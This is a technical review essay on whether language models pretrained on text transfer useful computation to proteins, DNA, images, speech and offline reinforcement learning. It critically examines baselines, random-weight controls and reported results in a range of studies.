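In *Reprogramming Pretrained Language Models for Protein Sequence Representation Learning*, Vinod, Chen and Das (2023) point out that English and proteins both have long-range dependencies and both follow Zipf's law, by which an item's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. Zipf's law is weak evidence of a shared grammar, because random typing that includes spaces also produces "words" that roughly follow it. In the journal version, Vinod, Chen and Das (2025) add that evolution permits only some protein domains (long stretches of a protein with their own fold), and they compare this restriction to the rules of a language. But the models in these experiments receive single amino acids, which are more like letters than words, so a text model would have to learn the "words" from a few thousand labelled proteins before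 any knowledge of grammar could help.

The grammar hypothesis may still be right, but the evidence for it is a single run in which the pretrained weights scored 1.7 points higher than weights with the same means and spreads.

### Reprogramming English models

Vinod and colleagues reported much stronger results with a method called reprogramming, which trains a mapping into a frozen model so that the model performs a new task. They start with BERT, already trained to classify English sentences, and represent each amino acid as a weighted mix of a few English word embeddings:

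V_T = Θ · V_S

V_S has one row for each English token, and V_T has one for each amino acid. Only Θ is trained, and most of its entries are zero. BERT's labels are then reassigned, so that "positive" might stand for toxic and "negative" for non-toxic.

The 2023 version gives these results, with rank correlation for stability and accuracy for the rest:

| Task | Reprogrammed BERT | Protein-pretrained model | LSTM from scratch |
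|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary structure (helix, strand or neither) | 84.1% | 80.1% | 62.3% |
| Stability | 0.849 | 0.738 | 0.660 |
| Remote homology | 24.1% | 26.5% | 24.5% |
| Solubility | 94.3% | 87.2% | 85.6% |
| Antimicrobial or not | 90.0% | 88.3% | 87.4% |
| Toxic or not | 96.1% | 93.7% | 68.9% |

If these numbers are right, a frozen English model beats models pretrained on millions of proteins, but there are several reasons to doubt the numbers. Vinod and colleagues write that their method wins on every task, but it loses to both baselines on homology. In the journal version, they claim a better or similar score on six of eight tasks and still list homology as a 2.3% improvement.

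Some of the baselines are too low. On secondary structure, Rao and colleagues got 71% from an LSTM trained from scratch and 69% from the raw sequence, compared with 62.3% here. About 82% of the proteins in the toxicity data belong to one class, so an LSTM at 68.9% does worse than always predicting that class. In a second set of runs on the same 8,153 training proteins, the LSTM scored 93.7% and reprogrammed BERT 89.3%, which reverses the result. On homology, the baseline is too high, since the LSTM's 24.5% is twice what Rao and colleagues found.

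The spread between runs is also odd. The journal version averages five runs, and its mean for secondary structure is 84.1%, with a standard deviation of 21.8 points, so at least one run must have reached about 94%. NetSurfP-2.0, a specialised tool, gets 85%.

Vinod and colleagues claim that reprogramming is up to 100,000 times as data-efficient as protein pretraining (10,000 times in the journal version). They define data efficiency as accuracy divided by the number of protein sequences used, which excludes English text. Even with this definition, the largest ratio in their results is about 3,800. By the same measure, the LSTM trained from scratch on secondary structure is about 2,800 times as efficient as the protein model, only because it wasn't pretrained on the 31 million protein sequences. Effective data transferred would be a better measure.

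Vinod and colleagues report no random-weights control, which is the most important omission for the question of latent generality. In their results, a BERT pretrained on biomedical text did worse than the ordinary BERT on all eight tasks, so facts about proteins learned from text probably don't explain the benefit of pretraining.

*Reprogramming Pretrained Language Models for Antibody Sequence Infilling* (Melnyk, Chenthamarakshan and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to antibody design. An antibody binds its target mainly through six variable loops, and the task is to fill in missing loops given the rest of the chain. Melnyk and colleagues froze English BERT and trained one linear map from 30 protein tokens to BERT's 30,522 word tokens and another back. The two maps have about 1.8 million weights in total. They were trained on roughly 4,000 antibodies for each loop.

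The specialised baseline was ProtBert, pretrained on millions of proteins and then fully fine-tuned. The other baseline was English BERT, also fully fine-tuned. All three models recovered more than 30% of the true amino acids, a common threshold for useful designs. The frozen model's proposals were much more diverse than the baselines', by up to a factor of two. Uncertainty alone could produce such diversity, but a separate protein model scored the frozen model's loops as the most natural, which counts against that explanation.

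It is less clear that pretraining on English explains the difference. The two fully fine-tuned models both had accurate recovery and low diversity, although one was pretrained on English and the other on proteins. The difference is therefore more closely associated with freezing than with the pretraining data. A random-weights control would help test this too.

For DNA, *Efficient and Scalable Fine-Tune of Language Models for Genome Understanding* (2024) describes adapters for OPT-350M, a text model. The adapted model came first or second on nine of ten yeast datasets about histone marks (chemical tags on the proteins that DNA wraps around) when compared with DNABERT-2 and Nucleotide Transformer, both pretrained on DNA. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) also repurposed language models for genomics in *L2G*, and found that theirs could identify the short DNA patterns that regulatory proteins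 bind to. How impressive these results are depends on how good the DNA models are. Tang, Somia and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating the representational power of pre-trained DNA language models for regulatory genomics* that earlier evaluations showing a benefit from DNA pretraining used relatively simple datasets and baselines.

### Why protein pretraining helps

A text model that keeps up with a protein model might have learned something deep about sequences, or the task might need little of what the protein model learned. Li, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Reuse and Scaling*, ran 370 experiments on protein models that bear on the second possibility. They froze each model, trained a simple classifier or regression on its features, and compared four explanations for any benefit:

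| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The task reuses general features of protein biology | Larger models, deeper layers and longer pretraining all help |
| Architecture and sheer size are enough | Random weights do as well |
| Pretraining only gives the weights a sensible scale | Shuffled pretrained weights do as well |
| The task reuses only simple features | Early layers and early checkpoints do as well |

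Only secondary structure fitted the first explanation. On five other tasks, including predicting melting temperature and location in the cell, the pretrained models beat both random and shuffled weights, but using deeper layers or pretraining for longer did not improve the results. Most of the gain came in the first three to five layers, even in models with more than 30. Pretraining gave no benefit on two tasks. In one, models trained on single mutations of a virus protein had to predict the effects of several mutations at once, and random weights did about as well as pretrained ones, while in the other the raw sequence was enough.

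If a protein model's advantage on melting temperature comes from simple features in its first few layers, a text model could match it without a general ability to process sequences. The best tests of a text model would be tasks like secondary structure, where more protein pretraining keeps helping. Li and colleagues also found that random networks improved with size on two of the tasks, roughly in proportion to the pretrained ones. So if a larger frozen text model did better on proteins, that alone would not show that it had learned more from text.

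### From a DNA model into a text model

Fatehi (2026), in *Inter-Model Semantic Hub*, transferred information between a DNA model and language models without training either. The DNA model was Evo 2. For each of 8,319 human genes, Fatehi computed Evo 2's average features over the gene's DNA, x, and a language model's average internal state over the gene's symbol, protein name and description, t. A linear map then predicts the second from the first:

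P(x) = μ_t + (x − μ_x) · W

Here μ_x and μ_t are averages over the training genes. Ridge regression finds the W that minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. Because this problem has a closed-form solution, W can be computed without passing a training signal through the language model, which the linear map from images to GPT-J required.

To use the map, Fatehi puts placeholders in the prompt where the gene would be, lets the language model process the prompt through its first few blocks, and then overwrites the placeholders' internal states with the map's output. The rest of the model runs as usual. The test had 7,208 multiple-choice questions with five options, such as which biological pathway a gene belongs to, about genes that Fatehi had not used to fit the map. The questions never name the gene. Accuracies are in per cent, and the last two columns give the lead over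 shuffled DNA in points:

| Language model | Real DNA | Shuffled DNA | Lead of the map | Lead of the nearest training gene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 41.8 | 19.6 | 22.2 | 18.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.0 | 19.9 | 26.1 | 22.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.8 | 20.1 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 38.7 | 20.2 | 18.4 | 13.3 |

Shuffled DNA, random maps and the DNA of an unrelated gene all give chance accuracy. The map does about as well as a small connecting network trained for the purpose. Such networks are unreliable, with five training runs on Qwen3.6-27B giving leads from 0.8 to 24.3 points.

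The information that transfers is mostly the gene's identity. Replacing the map's output with the language model's own representation of the most similar training gene, as in the last column, gives 72% to 84% of the benefit. Deleting one letter near the start of a gene turns nearly all of the resulting protein into nonsense, yet in a follow-up on two larger models accuracy stayed within 0.3 points. A system that worked out what the sequence does would have lost accuracy. Fatehi also pasted the DNA into the prompt as letters, and all four original models stayed at chance. With the gene's symbol in the same prompts, they scored 41% to 59%. The models therefore had much of the needed knowledge but could not identify the gene from its letters.

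This is transfer of content rather than computation, because the attention layers trained on English don't have to compute anything over DNA. Evo 2 processes the sequence, the map converts the result into something close to the gene's name, and the language model recalls facts it learned from text.

However, the map does more than look up the nearest known gene. The questions in the same follow-up covered genes from yeast, a plant and microbes. For genes with no detectable human relative, copying the nearest human gene gave chance accuracy, while the map gave 36% to 40%. Evo 2's features must therefore carry some information about what kind of gene a sequence is, in a form that a linear map can align with English descriptions. But this result concerns how the two models organize information, and the language model still supplies only what it had already learned.

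The failure with letters does not refute the general computation explanation either. Fatehi's prompts required the models to recognise particular genes, with no worked examples to learn from, whereas GPT-2 had thousands of labelled proteins and a trainable interface. A model could be good at learning patterns in unfamiliar sequences and still be unable to identify a gene from its opening letters.

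## Images and speech

Fatehi's DNA map passed features from another network into a frozen language model, which then supplied facts it had learned from text. Researchers have done much the same with images and speech. They have also put part of a frozen language model inside an image classifier that produces no text. Both kinds of experiment send image features through weights trained on text. In the classifier, those weights can help only by processing the features, but a whole language model that answers in words can also use facts about the world that it learned from text, and those facts can account for much of its score.

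### One frozen block in an image classifier

Pang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Frozen Transformers in Language Models Are Effective Visual Encoder Layers*, took the last block of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, and put it near the end of a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches:

z = E(x), z′ = L₂(B(L₁(z))), y = D(z′)

Here x is the image, E the ViT's own blocks, B the frozen LLaMA block and D the classifier that outputs the label y. L₁ and L₂ are linear layers that convert between the widths of the two networks. Pang and colleagues trained everything except B from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This is far more training than in the GPT-2 experiment on CIFAR-10, which trained only a small interface.

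Image patches don't come one after another as words do, so Pang and colleagues removed the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. They also removed LLaMA's position embeddings. The frozen attention layer therefore runs under conditions that were absent from its pretraining, and they find it surprising that it helps at all.

These are the results for ViT-S, a small version, in per cent. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

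| Network | 100 epochs | 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S alone | 75.3 | 80.1 |
| With the frozen LLaMA block | 75.8 | 80.7 |
| With L₁ and L₂ but no LLaMA block | 75.5 | 80.4 |
| With the LLaMA block, fine-tuned | 76.8 | 78.9 |

The third network has as many trainable weights as the second, but replaces the block with a simple nonlinearity and a layer norm. It gets half of the 0.6-point gain, so the block itself adds 0.3 points. That is a very small gain, and Pang and colleagues don't report how much results vary across repeated runs. Adding the block helps a bigger ViT more, by 1.1 points on ImageNet and 3.5 points on a set of deliberately difficult photographs. They also report small gains on videos, 3D point clouds and the paths of cars.

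Fine-tuning the block helps when training is short but hurts when it is long. The fine-tuned network ends with a lower loss on its training images than the network with the frozen block, but a higher loss on new images, so it is overfitting. Freezing therefore works better in long training at least partly because a frozen block can't memorise the training set.

An appendix compares the LLaMA block with a block of the same size that starts from random weights. The network with the random block scores only 76.9%, but this is weak evidence for text pretraining because Pang and colleagues trained the random block along with everything else. The score is also 3.2 points below ViT-S with nothing added, which suggests that training went badly, and they mention optimisation problems. A frozen random block would have been the right comparison, but they don't report one.

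Two other results favour the pretrained weights, though neither is conclusive. Blocks from different depths of LLaMA are the same size but give quite different accuracies, so the particular weights matter, though their scale may also differ between depths. Blocks from OPT, another family of language models, help more when they come from larger models. At 100 epochs, a block from the 125-million-parameter OPT lowers accuracy from 75.3% to 71.6%, while one from the 6.7-billion-parameter version raises it to 76.3%. Pang and colleagues say the benefit "emerges" with scale. However, they had to use a lower learning rate when training with the two smallest blocks, and larger models have wider blocks, which might give the classifier more features to use even if the weights were random.

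### The information filtering hypothesis

Pang and colleagues suggest that the frozen block picks out the informative patches and amplifies their effect on the prediction. ViT classifies an image from one extra token, which collects information from the patches through attention. If G stands for the frozen block's processing and L₂ together, u_v for the features of patch v and w_v for its attention weight, the summary token is roughly

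G(Σ w_v · u_v)

The hypothesis treats this as proportional to

Σ w_v · G(u_v)

so that G can boost a patch showing the object even when the attention weights are poor. The two expressions are equal if G is linear, which it isn't, so this is a heuristic rather than a derivation.

The attention weights are noisy. The patches with the strongest features match the outline of the object more closely than those with the highest attention weights. The match also improves at L₁, before the image reaches the frozen block, so some of the filtering must happen in the trained part of the network. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that the hypothesis can't separate the roles of different layers and doesn't explain how training gets the image features to work with the frozen block. The hypothesis also leaves open whether training on text was needed, since a frozen random block might produce the same maps.

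Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, ran the missing control on a related design. They put a small frozen text model, made for turning sentences into vectors, between an image network and its classifier. The task was to tell men from women in photographs of faces. In training, nearly all the women were blonde and the men were not, so a network that relied on hair colour would fail on blonde men and on women with other hair colours. The scores are means over three seeds:

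| Between image network and classifier | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.3 ± 1.2 |
| Two trained linear layers | 62.3 ± 2.8 |
| The same, with a frozen random text model | 57.4 ± 8.1 |
| The same, with shuffled pretrained weights | 70.9 ± 0.1 |
| The same, with the pretrained text model | 75.9 ± 1.8 |

The shuffled weights still give two thirds of the gain, much as random weights of the right scale recovered most of the benefit on some tasks in the GPT-2 experiments. Another 5 points depend on how the weights are arranged, which is the best evidence so far that a frozen text model adds something useful to a pure image task.

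But it can't be the kind of information filtering Pang and colleagues describe, because Gowda and colleagues feed each image to the text model as a single token, which leaves attention no other tokens to weight differently. They also ran this control only on the faces, because the text model had its largest effect on tasks with misleading cues. On CIFAR-10, the text model lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 93.4%. Part of that drop may come from the optimiser, since the plain network scored 92.3% when they trained it with the optimiser they used for the text model.

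### Pictures for a whole language model

Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, kept a 7-billion-parameter language model frozen and trained an image network in front of it. The image network turned each picture into two vectors the size of word embeddings. Training on three million captioned pictures adjusted it to maximise

Σ log p(y_l | v(x), y_1, …, y_(l−1))

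where v(x) stands for the two vectors and y_1, y_2 and so on are the words of the caption.

They then tested the system on questions about pictures, which it had not trained on. The columns give the number of worked examples in the prompt, and the scores are in per cent:

| System | 0 examples | 1 example | 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen language model | 29.5 | 35.7 | 38.2 |
| Same, trained with blacked-out pictures | 26.2 | 33.5 | 33.3 |
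| Language model fine-tuned as well | 24.0 | 28.2 | 29.2 |
| Everything trained from scratch | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Most of the score doesn't require seeing the picture, which adds only 2 to 5 points. Someone who knows that bananas are usually yellow can answer many questions about a picture of bananas without seeing it. Comparing scores with and without the picture is more useful here than a random-weights control, because a frozen language model with random weights can't write English and would fail however well it processed the picture.

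The system also reused facts learned from text. Shown an aeroplane and asked who invented it, it could name the Wright brothers, although its training captions used general words such as "person" in place of names. On questions that need outside knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter model got 12.6% right with four examples, and a 400-million-parameter one got 6.6%.

Another test comes closer to showing that the system reuses computation. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues showed it pictures from two categories labelled with made-up words, "dax" and "blicket", and asked it to name a new picture. With five pictures of each, it was right 58.9% of the time, against 45.3% for a blind version and 50% for guessing between the two words. To do this, the frozen attention layers have to relate the new picture to earlier ones in the prompt, which they could have learned to do only from text. But the effect is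 weak. A specialised method got 84.2%, and with five categories the system was barely above chance.

### What the image network has learned from language

In those experiments the image network learned from captions, so it could have adapted itself to whatever the language model needed. Merullo and colleagues ruled that out by freezing the image network too and training only a linear map into GPT-J. They compared image networks that had seen different amounts of language in their own training:

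| Image network | Language in its training | Caption score | Animals named correctly | Questions, 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, random weights | None | 4.8 | 0.4% | 37.4% |
| BEIT | None | 22.3 | 13% | 31.7% |
| ResNet | Class labels | 36.2 | 43% | 39.2% |
| BEIT, fine-tuned | Class labels | 51.0 | not reported | not reported |
| CLIP | Full captions | 54.9 | 59% | 40.3% |

The caption score, CIDEr-D, rewards captions for using the informative words that people used to describe the same picture. The score rises with the amount of language in the image network's training. The networks also differ in design and in the number of vectors they pass to GPT-J, and Merullo and colleagues did not control for these differences. But the two BEIT rows use the same design and the same images, and adding class labels more than doubles the score. Class labels sort the world into human categories,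 and GPT-J learned those same categories from text.

BEIT was trained only to fill in hidden parts of images, but GPT-J could still use some of the information in its features. When a caption named the wrong animal, it was usually a similar one, about as similar as in the mistakes made with CLIP. So a network trained without text arranges animals partly as a language model does, by traits such as fur or habitat, but not finely enough to tell one species from another. Simple classifiers trained directly on BEIT's features also had trouble with fine categories, so the linear map was not the only source of error.

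Question answering again depended mostly on the language model. GPT-J scored 37.0% without a picture, 40.3% with CLIP's features and 31.7% with BEIT's. Training more weights made little difference. A system that also trained the image network and small layers added to GPT-J scored 41.5% on the questions and did worse than the linear map on captions.

### Speech through one linear layer

Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026), in *Are All Models Multimodal?*, did the same for speech. They took the encoder of Whisper-Small, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, and trained one matrix to convert its output, frame by frame, into inputs for a frozen language model:

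input = Norm(Norm(h) · W + b)

Here h is the encoder's output for one short stretch of sound, and the two Norms are layer norms, also trained. For Google's Gemma-3-4B, the interface has about 2 million weights. Kielian and colleagues trained it on 960 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of English recordings with transcripts, and had the language model write out what was said. The figures are word error rates in per cent, for the easier and the harder test set:

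| What writes the words | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.98 | 7.31 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.24 | 8.02 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.33 | 9.96 |
| Whisper-Small's own decoder | 4.05 | 8.36 |

Two of the language models beat the decoder built for the encoder, but the comparison favoured them. The interface had been trained on LibriSpeech and Whisper had not, and the scoring counted some of the numerals and abbreviations that Whisper's decoder wrote as errors. With fairer scoring, the decoder's error rates drop to 3.44% and 7.55%, and Gemma-3 still does better, at 2.88% and 7.16%. Kielian and colleagues conclude only that a linear interface is enough, not that the resulting system is the better recogniser. With a second encoder, from Moonshine, a recogniser trained on LibriSpeech, no language model beat the original decoder.

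Gemma-3-4B was also pretrained on images. Gemma-2-2B was not, and it does nearly as well, so earlier training on non-text inputs isn't necessary.

The speech encoders do much of the processing before the language model receives their output. Whisper and Moonshine were both trained to turn speech into text, so their encoders, like CLIP and unlike BEIT, learned from language. A speech encoder trained on sound alone would be a harder test, but Kielian and colleagues didn't include one.

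Still, the interface's outputs point in quite different directions from any word embedding, so it does not simply convert sounds into them. The typical cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) between an output and its nearest token embedding is 0.11 to 0.14, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 between a real token and its nearest neighbour. A frozen language model can evidently use inputs unlike anything in its vocabulary, if training has found the right ones.

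Such an interface is hard to use with a different language model, although word embeddings convert well. Kielian and colleagues took the 82,663 tokens that Gemma-3 shares with Qwen3-4B and replaced their embeddings in Gemma-3 with linearly mapped ones from Qwen3-4B. On a common-sense test where these tokens make up at least 79% of the text, accuracy fell only from 78.7% to 77.5%. They then used the same kind of linear map, called a bridge, to convert the output of a speech interface trained for one language model into input for another. Bridges fitted on words or text never worked. Across 113 configurations and 628,167 transcribed utterances, none had an error rate below 50%.

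A bridge fitted on the speech interface's own output did work, with error rates of 3.22% and 7.53% for the best pair. But it usually failed on the output of an interface for the other speech encoder, unless it had been fitted on output from both. Fitting a bridge also requires paired speech and text, as training a new interface does. So the success of a linear interface does not mean that any kind of data can be translated once and for all into a common code.

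### Which text helps with images

In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied how pretraining text affects a language model's performance on images. They pretrained over a hundred language models on different mixtures of text, connected each to an image network and tested them on 16 sets of questions about pictures. Before testing, they trained a small connecting network with everything else frozen, then fine-tuned on 3.5 million instructions, 2 million of them with pictures. Because of this fine-tuning, the results are more about which models are good starting points for training than about what frozen models can do.

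Text that describes how things look helps, but a small amount is enough. Text that involves reasoning, such as code, mathematics and science, keeps helping until it makes up about 75% of the mixture. The best mixture for images was about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description. The differences are modest, with average accuracy of 32.7% for the best mixture and 30.7% for the worst of the 30 in that search. Each figure comes from one seed.

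Han and colleagues distinguish a "reasoning prior" from a "perception prior". The benefit of reasoning text appeared with three different image networks, two of which had learned from images alone. Perception depended more on the image network and the fine-tuning data, and a broad sample of web text helped it most. Han and colleagues suggest that reasoning learned from text is largely independent of modality.

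This supports the general computation explanation, since code rarely describes what things look like. But the test questions are in words, and some are science or mathematics problems with a diagram attached. A model that reasons better about text would score higher on these even if it processed images no better. Han and colleagues show that models can "hack" visual tasks with language. Tasks such as counting objects and judging depth provide more convincing evidence. Models pretrained on code, mathematics or academic text were among the best at these, along with those pretrained on text about art and food.

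### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible explanation for why a linear map between an image network and a language model works. It proposes that networks trained on different data converge on the same statistical model of reality. Pictures and sentences both reflect the same world, and a good enough model of either has to capture how that world is arranged. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things.

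Huh and colleagues measured convergence between vision and language models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found its nearest neighbours according to a vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours according to a language model, then counted how many the two lists shared. The overlap was larger for better language models. But the highest score was only 0.16, where 1 would mean identical neighbours, and they leave open whether that counts as strong or weak agreement.

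They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Some training methods teach a network to tell things that occur together from things paired at random. Such a network ends up with similarities between its vectors that match, up to a constant,

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

which measures how much more often a and b occur together than chance would predict. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, events occur together equally often in both, and the two networks learn the same similarities. Colours give a real example: models trained on text place them in nearly the same layout as one computed from which colours appear together in photographs.

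Real descriptions leave things out, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues accept that their proof doesn't cover such cases. They found that longer captions agree better with the pictures, as one would expect if missing information limits the agreement.

The hypothesis attributes transfer to shared content. Huh and colleagues stress that it does not imply that a model trained on language can immediately process raw images. The hypothesis fits Merullo and colleagues' results fairly well, including BEIT's success at a coarse level, although full convergence would have made class labels and captions unnecessary. It does not explain GPT-2's performance on bit strings, because random bits are not a view of any world.

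Critics have questioned both the measurements behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis and its philosophy. Gröger and colleagues (2026) challenge it on technical grounds in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), their work implies that some of the apparent agreement between models may be spurious correlation, which becomes easier to find as the number of possible correlations grows. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that a model's performance is linked to its agreement with other models only when agreement is measured by nearest neighbours.

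The philosophical objections concern what the networks are supposed to converge on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings from different modalities line up but rejects the Platonic reading, arguing that no representation can converge to events in the world because those events are not a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* raises the disjunction problem, an old puzzle about what fixes the content of a mental state. If squirrels and trees nearly always appear together, a correlation can't determine whether a feature stands for squirrels, for trees or for either.

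These objections count more against the broader claim about reality than against the idea that shared content explains transfer. Merullo and colleagues tested whether their map could get GPT-J to name animals in photographs, rather than relying on a similarity score. The photographs came from a dataset the map was not fitted on, and with CLIP as the image encoder, GPT-J named the animal 59% of the time.

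## Control tasks and games

The facts that help a language model describe a photograph help little in moving a simulated leg, where the input is a list of numbers, such as joint angles, and the output is another. If text pretraining improved performance on control tasks, that would therefore be better evidence of general computation than a good caption. A language model can also control a robot through text prompts alone, but most of the evidence on transfer comes from experiments that feed in the numbers directly and train at least part of the network.

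### Offline reinforcement learning as sequence prediction

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward. It has to learn a rule for choosing actions that maximises its total reward, normally by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed log of what another agent did, and that other agent was often mediocre.

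The Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, turns this into sequence prediction. It replaces each reward with the return-to-go, the sum of all rewards from that step to the end:

R_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_N

The log then becomes the sequence R_1, s_1, a_1, R_2, s_2, a_2 and so on, where s is a state and a is an action. Three linear layers turn returns, states and actions into embeddings, and the transformer learns to predict each action from everything before it. To use the trained network, a researcher sets the first return-to-go to a high number. The network then outputs actions like those that led to high returns in the log.

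Most of the tests use three simulated bodies that have to move forward: HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. The logs come from D4RL, a standard collection. Its "medium" logs record a half-trained agent, its "medium-replay" logs record that agent's training, and its "medium-expert" logs combine the medium logs with runs by a good agent. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert.

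### Pretraining on Wikipedia

Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022), in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, started the Decision Transformer from pretrained weights instead of random ones, then trained all the weights on the logs. One of their models had the same three layers as the standard Decision Transformer and had learned from 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. These are the averages over nine logs:

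| Starting weights | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random (the standard Decision Transformer) | 74.7 |
| Small model pretrained on Wikipedia | 78.3 |
| GPT-2 | 80.1 |
| Text half of CLIP | 76.3 |
| ImageGPT, pretrained to predict pixels one by one | 3.7 |

The gains were uneven, though Reid and colleagues foresaw a future in which "everyone should use a pre-trained language model for offline RL". The medium log for Hopper accounts for 44% of the small model's total gain, with the score rising from 67.6 to 82.1. The pretrained scores are means of three seeds, while the baseline scores come from the original Decision Transformer paper. On four Atari games, the differences were mostly small compared with the spread between seeds. In Breakout, for example, the small model scored 280 ± 64 and the baseline 268.

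They also reported that pretraining made training 3 to 6 times faster, but their timings show a speedup of 4.2 to 4.6 times for the small model and 2.2 to 2.7 times for GPT-2. These figures exclude the six hours spent pretraining the small model on Wikipedia.

### The same model with its blocks frozen

All of those scores come from full fine-tuning. Reid and colleagues also froze the attention and feedforward layers of the small Wikipedia model and trained only the linear layers for returns, states and actions. On the medium logs this did much worse:

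| Task | Wikipedia model, all weights trained | Wikipedia model, frozen | Decision Transformer from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 43.3 | 26.4 | 42.6 |
| Walker2d | 77.8 | 63.3 | 74.0 |
| Hopper | 82.1 | 57.7 | 67.6 |

The frozen model scores lower on all three tasks than a network that never saw any text. The main reported gain therefore depends on fine-tuning, and shows at most that text pretraining gives a good starting point. Reid and colleagues suggest that freezing hurts because generating actions involves a higher-dimensional output than classifying images. That seems doubtful, since an action in Hopper is only three numbers, though they may have to be precise.

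This result doesn't show that frozen language models can't do control tasks. The model was tiny, and its trained interface was smaller than the one around GPT-2 in the image experiments. There was also no frozen model with random weights for comparison, so the frozen Wikipedia model may still have been better than a random one.

A result on robot arms shows the same pattern for an image network. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) compares versions of a control system that uses DINOv2, a network pretrained on images. The system succeeds on 97.0% of attempts when DINOv2 is fine-tuned, but on 77.2% when it is frozen, which is no better than the 78.1% achieved with an image network trained entirely from scratch.

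### Why pixels failed and what text contributed

Takagi (2022), in *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, found that gradient clipping may partly explain the score of 3.7 after image pretraining, which makes the score weaker evidence that text is special. At each training step, the software computes a gradient, a list of how much to adjust every weight, and clips it by scaling it down if its overall length exceeds 0.25. ImageGPT's gradients were nearly always at this limit, and a single layer norm at the start of the network accounted for most of their length. The clipping therefore removed most of the information about how large each adjustment should be.

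If this is right, image pretraining could work under other training settings. A later system that adapted ImageGPT with LoRA averaged 113.6 on three Atari games, close to the 117.7 of a Decision Transformer trained from scratch. But Atari's inputs are images, which may suit ImageGPT better than joint angles do.

Takagi also tested what GPT-2 contributes. In Takagi's own runs, GPT-2 beat a randomly initialized network of the same design on Hopper, by 79.5 to 67.7, but the two were within 0.2 points of each other on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Takagi then hid all earlier time steps, so that the network saw only the current return-to-go and state. GPT-2 learned faster than the random network on all three tasks. On Hopper it reached 83.7, while the random network scored −0.24, which is no better than acting at random. Replacing a single block of the random network with the corresponding GPT-2 block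 sped up learning on Hopper for every block except the second.

Takagi concludes that text pretraining probably gives the network "context-like information" that makes up for the missing steps. But Hopper may not require the earlier steps. GPT-2 scored higher without them, and Reid and colleagues found no benefit from extending the context from 20 steps to 60. The random network may also have failed to train in that run, and Takagi acknowledges that the analysis used only one seed.

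Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Markov Heads in Pretrained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give a more specific account. GPT-2 splits each attention layer into 12 heads, which compute their attention weights separately. In a given head, the score between tokens i and j is

e_i · A · e_j, with A = W_q · W_k

where e_i and e_j are the tokens' vectors (the second one transposed), W_q is the query matrix and W_k the transposed key matrix. If A has large positive numbers on its diagonal and small ones elsewhere, almost any vector gets a high score with itself, while its scores with unrelated vectors average out to about zero. Such a head attends mostly to the latest token, whatever the tokens mean. When the network predicts an action, the latest token is the current state.

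Zhao and colleagues call these Markov heads and found three among the 12 heads they list for GPT-2. Removing one of them changed the predicted actions more than removing other heads did. All three kept their form through fine-tuning, and Zhao and colleagues prove that Markov heads must keep it for a limited number of training steps if the gradients are small enough.

So GPT-2 does transfer a computation it learned from text, but a very simple one, attending to the latest input. This suits running and hopping tasks, where the current state is nearly all that matters. In PointMaze, where an agent needs information from much earlier steps, GPT-2 did worse than a Decision Transformer trained from scratch. Zhao and colleagues narrowed the gap by letting the network learn how much weight to give each attention head.

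In contrast, *DecisionLLM* (2026) found that in a similar task, Maze2D, a language model with pretrained weights got higher returns and trained more steadily than the same model with random weights. But both were trained with the same settings, and the re-test of GPT-2 on images showed how much shared settings can distort a comparison between networks that need different learning rates.

### Pretraining on random sequences

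If the network learns something useful for control from text, meaningless sequences should help less than text does. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested this with sequences from a random Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state.

The chain has 100 states. For each state i, the researchers drew 100 random numbers u_i1 to u_i100 and turned them into the probabilities of the next state:

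P(next is j | now at i) = exp(u_ij) / Σ_k exp(u_ik)

They started the chain in a random state and trained the network to predict each next state as if it were a word. The chain has very little structure to learn. If the numbers lie between 0 and 1, as they did in a companion dataset, no next state can be more than 2.7 times as likely as another.

The researchers used Reid and colleagues' code and the same small network, added a four-legged body called Ant to make 12 logs, and ran everything with 20 seeds:

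| Pretraining | Average final score | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 82.0 |
| Wikipedia | 69.9 | 82.8 |
| Independent random tokens | 71.3 | 82.5 |
| Random Markov chain | 73.6 | 84.7 |
| None, but 80,000 more training updates on the logs | 70.7 | not reported |

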